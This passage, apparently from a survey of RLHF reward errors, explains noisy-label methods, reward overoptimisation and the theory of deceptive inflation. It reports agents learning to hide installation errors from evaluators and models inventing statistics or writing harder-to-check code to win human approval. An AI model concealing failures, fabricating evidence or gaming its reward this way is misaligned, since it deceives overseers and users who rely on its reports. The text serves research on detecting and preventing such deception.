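Mistakes are rarely spread evenly, because raters tire over long answers, fall for a confident tone and struggle with close calls. Suppose they never err on short answers but mislabel 40% of long ones, so that the average error rate is 20%. Without correction, a true reward difference of 2 is learned as 2 between short answers but as 0.31 between long ones. Correcting all the labels for the average error rate raises the second figure only to 0.52 and makes the first infinite.

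The developer needs a separate flip rate for each pair but cannot estimate it from that pair's labels alone. If 58% of raters choose the better of two long answers, the true difference in reward could be 2 with 40% of labels flipped, or 0.31 with none flipped. A method can tell these cases apart only by assuming something about where mistakes occur.

Xu and colleagues assume that the flip rate is a logistic function of the answers' length, how improbable they are under the language model, and how clearly the model's current reward separates them. Their method, a variant of DPO, first trains the language model briefly, because language models tend to learn general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. It then alternates between fitting the flip rates and training the model further. If the estimated flip rate for a pair exceeds 50%, the method trains on the opposite label.

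They tested this by reversing labels in two public datasets and measuring how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly. With a one-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 68% with no added flips to 52% when 40% of labels were flipped. The new method's accuracy fell from 73% to 71%. With Llama-3.1-8B and 40% of labels flipped, the new method won 68.5% of comparisons against the starting model, and DPO won 56.1%.

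These results show how large the gains can be when the assumption is roughly right. Xu and colleagues generated the flips with a logistic function of their own list of features and reversed every pair that scored above a threshold, so the errors were unusually predictable. They did make the task harder for the method by letting it use only the length features. On UltraFeedback with no added flips, where any errors were the raters' own, the method's win rate was no better than DPO's.

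Another limitation is that the features record how much two answers differ in length, but not which one is longer. The method can therefore learn that long answers confuse raters, but not that raters favour the longer answer. It also cannot learn that raters favour a confident tone, because no feature measures it.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, work at a finer scale. A label covers a whole answer, while the fault may be in one phrase. In their example, a rejected answer wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital and then correctly calls it the country's largest city. DPO goes through the two answers token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and adds up how far the policy has shifted towards the preferred answer at each position. PORT gives each position $t$ a weight:

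$$w_t = \gamma \exp\big(-\rho\,(F_{\text{rejected},t} - F_{\text{chosen},t})\big)$$

Here $F$ is the rank, from 0 to 1, of the token's probability among all the tokens in the current batch. If the rejected token ranks much higher than the chosen one, the method gives the label less weight at that position because it may be wrong.

Zhu and colleagues derived the ideal weights from each pair's flip rate and each token's effect on the training update. These quantities are unavailable or take a lot of compute, so the method uses ranks instead. Over 8,752 tokens, the rank difference had a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces. With their settings of $\gamma = 1.5$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the weights run from about 1.1 to 2.0, so the least trusted position still gets more than half the weight of the most trusted.

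On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped at random, an automatic evaluator judged 53% of PORT's responses safe, compared with 38% of DPO's. With 20% flipped, the figures were 56% and 45%. When flips were more likely on close pairs, PORT's share fell to 49%, compared with 44% for the best competing method in that test. However, PORT discounts labels that contradict the model's existing tendencies, and some of those are correct labels from which the model had most to learn.

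### Recording how much better an answer is

Another way to limit the damage is to collect more information from each judgement. Raters often mark an answer as slightly better, better or significantly better, and developers have mostly used these grades by adding fixed bonuses to the Bradley-Terry loss. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead fit thresholds along with the rewards. Suppose the thresholds for the three grades are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If the first answer's reward is 2 higher than the second's, the model predicts that 27% of raters will call the first significantly better, 35% better and 20% slightly better. About 11% will see no real difference, and the rest will prefer the second answer.

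On 448 comparisons kept out of training, this model predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Fitting thresholds to already trained reward models gave at best 16% and 49%. Learning the thresholds also makes the model less sensitive to some labelling errors. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted labels by one grade, accuracy on a standard benchmark barely changed, even when they shifted every label. When they replaced 25% of the labels at random, the model performed about as well as with none replaced.

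The graded model also made smaller mistakes. It misranked 282 benchmark pairs by an average margin of 0.5, while a plain Bradley-Terry model misranked 433 by an average of 3.8. This could matter a good deal in training, because a policy gains most from large errors in its favour, but Afsharrad and colleagues did not train policies with these reward models. The comparison of margins may also overstate the improvement, because the method needs a penalty on large thresholds that tends to shrink the scale of its rewards. On the same benchmark, a simpler use of the grades had a higher average score in three of the six combinations of base model and dataset.

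### Why a reward model passes its tests and fails in training

A reward model trained on perfect labels can still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers is a certain kind of nonsense, which the reward model scores 10, and every other answer scores about 0. Only about one test pair in 5,000 contains the nonsense, so it has almost no effect on measured accuracy.

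Training changes how often nonsense appears. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the starting model. With $\beta = 2$, nonsense makes up 1.5% of the trained policy's output. With $\beta = 1$ it makes up 69%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ nearly all of it. The average reward rises as $\beta$ falls. Test accuracy weights all mistakes in a sample of ordinary answers equally, while training concentrates on the mistakes with the highest reward, however rare they were at first.

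Leo Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against those. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and its starting point, then levelled off and fell, while the reward used for training kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

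Aouad and colleagues propose one. They treat the choice of a response as picking from a set of independent draws from a normal distribution, with comparisons as the only information about which draws are good. However the developer uses the comparisons, the expected gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

In this formula, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards among responses, $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root of $K$ matches the rising part of the earlier curves. The other term shows that the amount of data limits how much divergence a policy can benefit from, so the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If $p$ is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the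 ceiling by only about a fifth.

In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the gains. It also held with noisy labels. But the theory assumes that rewards are independent across responses, so it leaves out errors shared by a whole class of answers, such as a preference for length.

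*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy. The judges were language models that compared two short stories. Some wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached higher ratings from a separate gold judge.

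In one comparison, training raised the accuracy of a four-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60% to 83%, but the original judge had produced the better writer by the end of policy training. The policy that learned from the improved judge peaked at a rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, when the policy that learned from the original judge stood at 542. The improved judge would have produced the better writer if policy training had stopped at that peak.

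It is less clear that verdict-only judges are better in general. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different algorithms, and their gold judge was a verdict-only model, so it may have shared biases with the judges that did well. A smaller follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive. The gap between accuracy on fixed examples and usefulness in training is better supported, since Raychev and colleagues cite three earlier papers that found it with other reward models.

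### Being cautious about high scores

One common way to guard against mistakenly high scores is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting points, and combine their scores. Suppose one of five models gives the nonsense answer a 10 and the others give it −2. The average is 0.4. Subtracting the standard deviation of the scores, as a penalty for disagreement, gives −4.4, well below an ordinary answer that all five score at 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends ensembles as a practical way to estimate uncertainty in the reward. Ensembles remove errors that arise by chance in a single model, but not errors that all the models learn from the same data. They also require the developer to train and run several models.

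Robust optimisation needs only one reward model. The developer imagines an opponent who may change the scores for a prompt by a total of $\delta$, and chooses the policy that does best against the most damaging change. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compare two ways of defining damage. The opponent minimises the policy's average reward in the usual worst-case version, whereas in theirs it maximises the policy's regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy for the changed scores.

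Suppose three answers score 3, 2 and 0, and $\delta$ is 2. The opponent hurts a policy's average reward most by lowering the score of the answer it gives most often, so the policy does best by giving each of the first two answers half the time. The opponent causes the most regret by raising the score of a good answer that the policy rarely gives, so the policy then does best by giving the first answer 75% of the time and the second 25%. If the original scores were right, this second policy earns 2.75 on average, compared with 2.5 for the even split.

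Wang and colleagues prove that the regret version does at least as well as the worst-case version whenever the reward model ranks answers correctly, even if its scores are inaccurate. When the ranking is wrong, the regret version can do worse. If the top-ranked answer in the example were nonsense, the regret version would give it 75% of the time.

In practice the method adds a bonus to high-scoring sampled answers that the policy rarely gives, and allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from its starting point. This takes little extra computation. Wang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on a policy with half a billion parameters, and used a second reward model to judge true quality. One alternative was GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt.

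| Method | Highest gain in true quality | Gain in training reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one reward model | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO, one reward model | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble with a penalty for disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case optimisation | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret, simpler version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Ensembles and worst-case optimisation did worse here than no protection, partly because the measure scores each method at its peak. The score does not reflect how slowly a method declines after that, even though a developer without the second reward model would not know when to stop. Wang and colleagues also used the stronger evaluator to tune their method's settings, and a developer outside an experiment would need new human judgements to do this. Even with the best method, the training reward overstated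 the improvement by 1.10, which is a large gap.

### New judgements and written criteria

Caution limits the harm from an error but doesn't correct it. To correct it, people have to judge what the policy now produces. In 5,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, raters would see the nonsense about once. After a round of training with $\beta = 1$, they would see it in most comparisons and could rate it poorly, and the next reward model would learn to give it a low score.

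The next policy may then find a different error. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports an analysis by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining the reward model on updated human feedback slowed overoptimisation, but each round helped less than the one before. Every round also requires human labour and delays training. Letting the old judge compare newly collected outputs would save the labour, but the quality of the outputs can still collapse. Raychev and colleagues used the old judge this way at every training step, and the quality of the stories still collapsed with the improved reasoning judge.

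Written rubrics address a different source of error, the need to infer why a rater preferred an answer. For each prompt, someone lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. An AI judge checks the answer against the list, and the reward is the total score. For the question about South Africa's president, a rubric might give three points for naming Cyril Ramaphosa, one for suggesting a recent source and none for length.

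A rubric makes the standard explicit, so other people can inspect and dispute it. Writing one for every prompt takes expert time, while a general rubric will miss what matters in particular cases. Training also doesn't reward the policy for doing well on anything the rubric omits. The refund software from the first section would get full marks if its rubric covered speed and passing tests but not the safeguard against double payments. The AI judge that applies the rubric can still make errors, and its accuracy on a fixed set of answers probably predicts its performance in training as poorly as it did for the judges of short stories. Having two models argue before the judge might also reduce such errors.

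None of these methods would help if every labeller overlooked that safeguard. The labels would agree, so estimating the flip rate would not reveal the error. All the members of an ensemble would learn the same preference, and labellers using grades might well mark the faster version as significantly better. New comparisons would contain the same mistake. Robust optimisation would spread the policy over more answers, but answers that kept the safeguard would not score higher for it.

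The experiments could not have revealed such a mistake either. They measured success against clean versions of the same labels, another reward model or a general-purpose language model, and whatever the original raters overlooked is also missing from the first two. A developer would need information that the labellers lacked or did not use, such as a record of the deleted step, to find the missing safeguard.

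## What does a system learn when the evaluator sees only part of its work?

The labeller who compared two versions of the refund software saw the test results and a summary, and neither mentioned the deleted safeguard. Similarly, ChatGPT users often rate an answer without seeing the web pages that the model read to write it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches a system when the evaluator sees only part of what the system did or of its effects, which is called partial observability. They assume that the evaluator has fixed values and makes unlimited comparisons, so the failures they find don't come from changing values or too little data.

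### Rewarding what the evaluator believes

Let $\zeta$ be everything that happens in a run and $G(\zeta)$ its value to the evaluator. The evaluator sees only $o = O(\zeta)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. The belief gives each possible run $\zeta'$ a probability $B(\zeta'|o)$. The evaluator then values what they see at the average over these possibilities:

$$V(o) = \sum_{\zeta'} B(\zeta'|o)\, G(\zeta')$$

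When comparing two runs, the evaluator follows the Bradley-Terry rule with $V$ in place of $G$. If the evaluator saw everything, $V$ would equal $G$, and unlimited comparisons would reveal $G$ up to a constant. Ordinary RLHF assumes that this is the case and treats each choice as a judgement of the run itself. What it actually learns, again up to a constant, is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\zeta) = V(O(\zeta))$$

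$G_{\text{obs}}$ measures how good a run looks to the evaluator. Two runs that look the same get the same score, however much they differ, so an improvement that the evaluator cannot see does not raise the score. Training then moves the policy towards runs with a high $G_{\text{obs}}$.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software. The version below is simplified and uses easier numbers. The installer prints a message only if something goes wrong. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so the log is clean after either a success or a hidden failure. A success is worth 1 and a visible failure 0. A hidden failure is worth −1, because the user goes on to rely on software that isn't there.

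Suppose the evaluator believes that a clean log means success with probability 0.8. A clean log scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) = 0.6$. A hidden failure leaves a clean log, so it also scores 0.6, while a visible failure scores 0. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide its failures, even though the evaluator would much rather know about them. If that probability falls below 0.5, a clean log scores below 0, so hiding a failure scores less than showing it.

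But distrust causes a different problem. At a trust of 0.4, a clean log scores −0.2 even when the installation succeeded. The agent can avoid this by printing a long log that proves the installation worked. Suppose half of all installations succeed, and reading the long log is enough of a nuisance to cut the value of a success from 1 to 0.5.

| What the agent does | True average value | Learned score, trust 0.8 | Learned score, trust 0.4 |
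|---|---|---|---|
| Logs errors only | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Hides errors | 0.00 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Prints the long log | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Logging only errors is best for the user, but it never scores highest. Hiding errors scores highest when trust is above 0.625, and the long log does when trust is below that. Lang and colleagues give another example in which no pattern of choices by the evaluator would lead RLHF to the best policy. The best action looks the same as a mediocre one but carries a small risk of a visibly bad result. If the evaluator rewards the shared appearance, the agent takes the mediocre action, which always produces that appearance. Otherwise, the agent pursues the bad result directly.

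A trust of 0.8 can be too low or too high, depending on the agent. If the agent never hides errors, a clean log always means success, and 0.8 is too low. Training then changes the agent until only half of its clean logs mean success, and 0.8 is too high. Lang and colleagues prove that the learned score would be right on average if the evaluator always knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. Someone who knew that the agent hides every failure would value its clean logs at 0, which is their true average value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. An evaluator who knew that much could judge the policy without looking at any logs.

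### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues use two quantities to measure the evaluator's error on a run. The overestimation error is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, and the underestimation error is the amount by which $G$ exceeds $G_{\text{obs}}$. Each is zero when there is no excess. Averaging these errors over a policy's runs gives $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$, and averaging $G$ and $G_{\text{obs}}$ gives the policy's true value $J$ and its apparent value $J_{\text{obs}}$.

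A policy shows *deceptive inflation* relative to a reference policy if it makes the evaluator overestimate its work more (a higher $\bar{E}^+$) and gets a better score (a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$). At a trust of 0.8, switching from logging errors to hiding them raises $\bar{E}^+$ from 0 to 0.8 and the score from 0.3 to 0.6.

A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower $\bar{E}^-$ and a lower $J$, meaning that the evaluator underestimates its work less but the work is worse overall. At a trust of 0.4, switching to the long log cuts $\bar{E}^-$ from 0.6 to 0 and the true value from 0.5 to 0.25. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but the two have no time left to discuss what to do next.

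Their main theorem covers cases where the policy that RLHF ranks highest is not truly best. Compared with a truly best policy that RLHF ranks lower, this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the evaluator chooses as described above, that comparisons are unlimited, and that a given state of the world always looks the same to the evaluator.

The proof is short. For any policy,

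$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

The policy that RLHF selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so $\bar{E}^+$ must be higher or $\bar{E}^-$ must be lower. For example, when the agent switches to hiding errors at a trust of 0.8, the difference rises from −0.2 to 0.6, entirely because $\bar{E}^+$ is higher.

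The theorem therefore describes the form of the harm when partial observability leads RLHF to a worse policy, but not how often this happens or how much worse the policy is. It also covers DPO, because DPO fits a policy to the same comparisons. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions. An agent can show deceptive inflation without representing the evaluator, because training reinforced the runs that looked good.

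Overestimation is also not a reliable sign of a bad policy. In one of the paper's examples, the best available action looks better than it is, and RLHF rightly selects it. In another, RLHF selects an action that is better than it looks but still much worse than the best one. An agent that starts in a bad position through bad luck may also give up a reward if collecting it would reveal the bad start.

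The analysis leaves out systems that tell the evaluator directly how things went, such as an AI asset manager that assures its client that their savings are growing. Lang and colleagues regard such reports as an additional problem.

### The installation experiments

In the paper's own version of the example, the agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The log always records a successful CUDA installation. If it doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either skipped it, which is worth 0, or hid a failure, which is worth $-5-r$, where $r$ is the penalty for hiding. A visible failure is worth −5. If the evaluator thinks that silence means a hidden failure with probability $p_{\text{hide}}$, hiding scores better than showing the failure when

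$$p_{\text{hide}} < \frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r = 1$, hiding a failure benefits the agent unless the evaluator is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. A less suspicious evaluator rates silence too highly because it gives too much weight to the possibility that the agent didn't try.

If the evaluator is even more suspicious, the agent may try things it shouldn't. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing, so the agent should stop after the drivers. An evaluator with $p_{\text{hide}} = 0.9$ values the resulting silence at −5.4. An open attempt to install CUDA is worth −3.5 on average, so RLHF trains the agent to make the attempt even though it will probably fail.

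In a second example, an agent can install NumPy, a Python package for numerical work. The installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so skipping the installation looks the same as succeeding. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence means success, RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation, because attempting it could produce a visible error.

Lang and colleagues tested these predictions in simulation, using formulas in place of a human evaluator. They fitted rewards to the evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible runs, then calculated the best policy for those rewards. In the CUDA example, they varied the penalty and the evaluator's suspicion, and the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the predictions failed in only four of the settings they tried. In those four, the agent used a detailed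 log when the theory predicted that it would skip the installation. The experiments confirm that a learning algorithm behaves as the theory predicts in a very small environment, but they involved no people or language models, so they don't show how often these effects occur in real training.

### What a developer could learn by modelling beliefs

In a 2017 experiment, people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to explain a possible remedy. If the developer knew that the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, they could attribute the evaluators' approval to grasping, and the system would learn to grasp the ball from the same feedback.

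Lang and colleagues had already asked how much this could achieve if the developer knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. In the simplified installation example, let $s$ be the value of a success and $h$ the value of a hidden failure, with a visible failure at 0. The developer knows that the evaluator's trust is 0.8 and learns from comparisons that a clean log is worth 0.6. This gives

$$0.8\,s + 0.2\,h = 0.6$$

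The true values, $s = 1$ and $h = -1$, satisfy the equation, but so do $s = 0.5$ and $h = 1$, which would make a hidden failure better than a success. More comparisons of the same logs would not show which pair is correct, because the evaluator would make the same choices in both cases.

Lang and colleagues call the set of undetectable changes to $G$ the *ambiguity*. A change $G'$ belongs to it if it satisfies two conditions. It must leave the evaluator's valuation of every observation the same, which means it lies in the kernel of the belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$. It must also be a change that someone could produce by altering the rewards of individual states, which means it lies in the image of $\Gamma$, the map that adds up the rewards along a run. They prove that unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the beliefs determine $G$ up to a constant and an element of

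$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \Gamma$$

In the NumPy example, only zero satisfies both conditions, so the developer can recover the true values. The evaluator cannot tell a skipped installation from a quiet success. But the states that occur when the agent skips NumPy also occur in other runs, which the evaluator can identify from their logs, and the developer can use those runs to work out that skipping is worth 0. If the evaluator's trust is 90% and silence is worth 4.5 to them, then $0.9\,s = 4.5$, where $s$ is the value of a quiet success, so $s = 5$.

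The CUDA example remains dangerously ambiguous even if the developer has a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent set errors to be discarded, so the developer can infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the evaluator's comparisons. Both are actually worth 10, but an evaluator who considers them equally likely would make the same choices if a success were worth 0 with errors logged and 20 with errors discarded. A developer who inferred 0 and 20 would train the agent to discard errors.

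Lang and colleagues also simulated a learning algorithm that took the evaluator's beliefs into account, and compared it with ordinary RLHF in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the belief-aware algorithm found it in both NumPy settings and one of the two CUDA settings. They attribute the CUDA success to luck, because the theory predicts that ambiguity remains there too. In a separate example, some of the values that fit the feedback lead to a policy even worse than the one from ordinary RLHF. A developer who models the evaluator's beliefs would therefore still need a way to choose safely among the values that fit, perhaps by acting cautiously when those values conflict.

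### How well must the developer know the beliefs?

In practice, nobody knows a real evaluator's beliefs, which differ between people and can't be inferred from choices alone. In the simplified example, an evaluator with a trust of 0.8 who values a hidden failure at −1 makes the same choices as one with a trust of 0.6 who values it at 0. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same difficulty in separating people's values from their mistakes. Developers could ask evaluators what they think happened, but their answers would be incomplete and sometimes wrong.

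Lang and colleagues reply with a result about approximate knowledge. Suppose the ambiguity is zero and the developer's version of the belief matrix is off by at most a small amount $\rho$. If the developer chooses the values $\tilde{G}$ that best fit the feedback under this version, then

$$\|\tilde{G} - G\| \le \rho \, \|G\| \, Q$$

where $Q$ depends on how clearly the evaluator's beliefs separate different values. Small errors about beliefs thus lead to small errors about values, and Lang and colleagues show that the resulting policy also loses only a limited amount of true value.

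However, $Q$ can be large. In the NumPy example, a developer who thinks the evaluator's trust is 80% when it is really 90% infers that a quiet success is worth 5.6, when its true value is 5. A developer who thinks the trust is 20% when it is really 10% infers 2.5, half the true value. The developer is off by ten percentage points both times, but the estimate is further off in the second case because a sceptical evaluator's reaction to silence carries little information about the value of success.

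The result also doesn't apply where ambiguity remains, as in the CUDA example. It assumes the evaluator has a probability for every possible history of the environment, so that the developer can estimate those probabilities roughly. An engineer reviewing forty changed files doesn't have a probability for every way those files might read. She may think the code is probably correct and fairly simple, and never consider refunds. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling what people believe about the features they care about.

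### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré develop this suggestion. They describe a run by a list of features, such as how simple a piece of code is or whether it contains a vulnerability. The true strength of feature $i$ in a run is $\lambda_i(\zeta)$, and the strength that the evaluator perceives is $\epsilon_i(o)$. If the evaluator attaches a reward $R_i$ to each feature, the true value of the run and the evaluator's score are

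$$G(\zeta) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\zeta)\, R_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, R_i$$

Because the rewards are the same in both formulas, the developer can infer them from the evaluator's scores and perceived features, then apply them to the true features.

In one example, an evaluator judges four blocks of code. One block is valid but contains a vulnerability that the evaluator misses. Because the evaluator doesn't perceive a vulnerability in any of the four, the scores contain no information about how bad one would be. A developer could fit the scores perfectly with a reward that favours vulnerabilities.

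Lang and Forré then add a fifth block, which is also valid but has a vulnerability that the evaluator notices. Suppose the evaluator gives this block a score of −4 and the block with the missed vulnerability a score of 1. The evaluator perceives the same features in both except for the vulnerability, so a vulnerability must be worth −5. The developer has now inferred the right values and can correct the score of the block with the missed vulnerability from 1 to −4, even though the evaluator is still wrong about that block.

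In general, the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible run can be written as a weighted sum of the features the evaluator perceives in the observations. In particular, for any bad feature that can occur, the evaluator must sometimes believe it is present. Labellers who never notice a missing safeguard in refund software don't meet this condition. If they notice it occasionally, their feedback could be enough, but only if the developer knows when they noticed it.

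The developer still needs a model of what the evaluator perceives, but it need not be exact. Lang and Forré define one belief model as *covering* another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and feedback that the other can. If the developer's model covers the evaluator's real one and leaves no ambiguity, any rewards in the developer's model that match the feedback also give the correct value of every run. The developer's model can use different features from the evaluator's and be more detailed. But a covering model leaves at least as much ambiguity as the real one, and often more.

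They show this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator looks from below and sees when the hand presses, but cannot tell some positions from their mirror images. The evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored. A developer who knows this, and knows that only pressing can earn a reward, can recover the evaluator's values without using the evaluator's features. If the developer doesn't assume that mirror images are equally good, the values are ambiguous again. A reward of 1 for pressing in one position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in the evaluator's expectations, so feedback could not rule it out.

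In practice, Lang and Forré suggest getting the features from a foundation model, a general-purpose model of the kind behind chatbots. Such a model turns its input into a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that simple weighted sums of these numbers often correspond to concepts that people use. The developer would give the model only what the evaluator saw and fit rewards to the model's internal numbers so that the rewards predict the evaluator's feedback. The developer would then give the model the full record and score that record with the same rewards. For the refund software, the rewards might come from cases in which a summary mentioned a removed safeguard and labellers objected. Given the changed files, the model might then recognise a removal that the summary left out.

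This is simplest when the evaluator lacks information that nobody could recover from the observation. If the evaluator saw the relevant code but didn't understand it, a capable model might notice a flaw the evaluator missed, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the evaluator approved of the flaw. The model therefore has to share the evaluator's blind spots while fitting the rewards. Lang and Forré propose telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal. A model told to imitate a person may change its answers while its internal numbers still reflect the flaw.

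Lang and Forré did not test the proposal. Their guarantee is also weaker for ordinary comparisons than for numerical scores, because comparisons leave an unknown constant that can affect the result when a model's internal numbers vary in overall size. Even if the fitted rewards predict the evaluator's feedback well, they may be wrong about full records, which look different from anything used to fit them. A policy trained on those rewards would tend to exploit these errors, as it does with an ordinary reward model.

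## Does training on human approval make models better at misleading people?

The theory of deceptive inflation predicts that RLHF can teach a system to look better than it is, but its tests used formulas in place of people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with human evaluators. After training, the models won more approval, but their answers were correct hardly any more often. A later re-examination found that some of the models had been missing most of the text they needed to answer correctly, so the experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first seemed. The evidence is better for chatbots trained on their own users' ratings.

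### An experiment with hurried evaluators

The first task used QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, against two reward models. One was task-specific, trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

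Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which was which. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per question. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

The second task was programming, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and problems from the APPS benchmark. Ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the substitute gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the benchmark's two easiest tests for that problem, and 0 otherwise. A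 program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

This substitute had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators' verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and the verdicts. The substitute therefore imitated the evaluators fairly well, including their habit of not testing difficult cases.

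| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The false positive rate in the last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so each pair of figures refers to the same problems. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

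The effect was widespread among evaluators. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question-answering settings and for nine of the ten programmers, although with so few programmers the statistical evidence for that increase is borderline. The programmers tried at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests.

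Both versions of the model invented evidence when answering the questions, but evaluators found the trained version's evidence more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the model supported it with made-up statistics. On the programming task, the trained model wrote denser code with fewer helper functions, which made errors harder to find by reading. One of its wrong programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and its clearer structure made the error easy to find.

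The programming result can arise without any persuasion. In an invented example, a model writes 70 wrong programs before training. Of these, 40 have obvious faults, which evaluators miss 10% of the time, and 30 have subtle faults, which they miss 56% of the time, so they approve 30% of the wrong programs. Training then removes most of the obvious faults, because those fail the easy tests, and leaves 12 programs with obvious faults and 58 with subtle ones. Evaluators now approve 48%, although they are as good as before at spotting each kind of fault. Both approval rates are close to the real ones. The measured rise is still a problem for anyone relying on the evaluators, but it doesn't show that the model learned to influence them.

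Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness and had people judge the results on 160 of the problems. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### What the models could read

While building on the experiment, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. This happened because the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. They had GPT-4o check whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question, and it rated the text insufficient for 88.6% of the training examples and 86.4% of the validation examples.

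The reward models were given the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument to score, but not the passage. They could learn which arguments sound right, but they couldn't check them against the passage. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer either, so it could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly.

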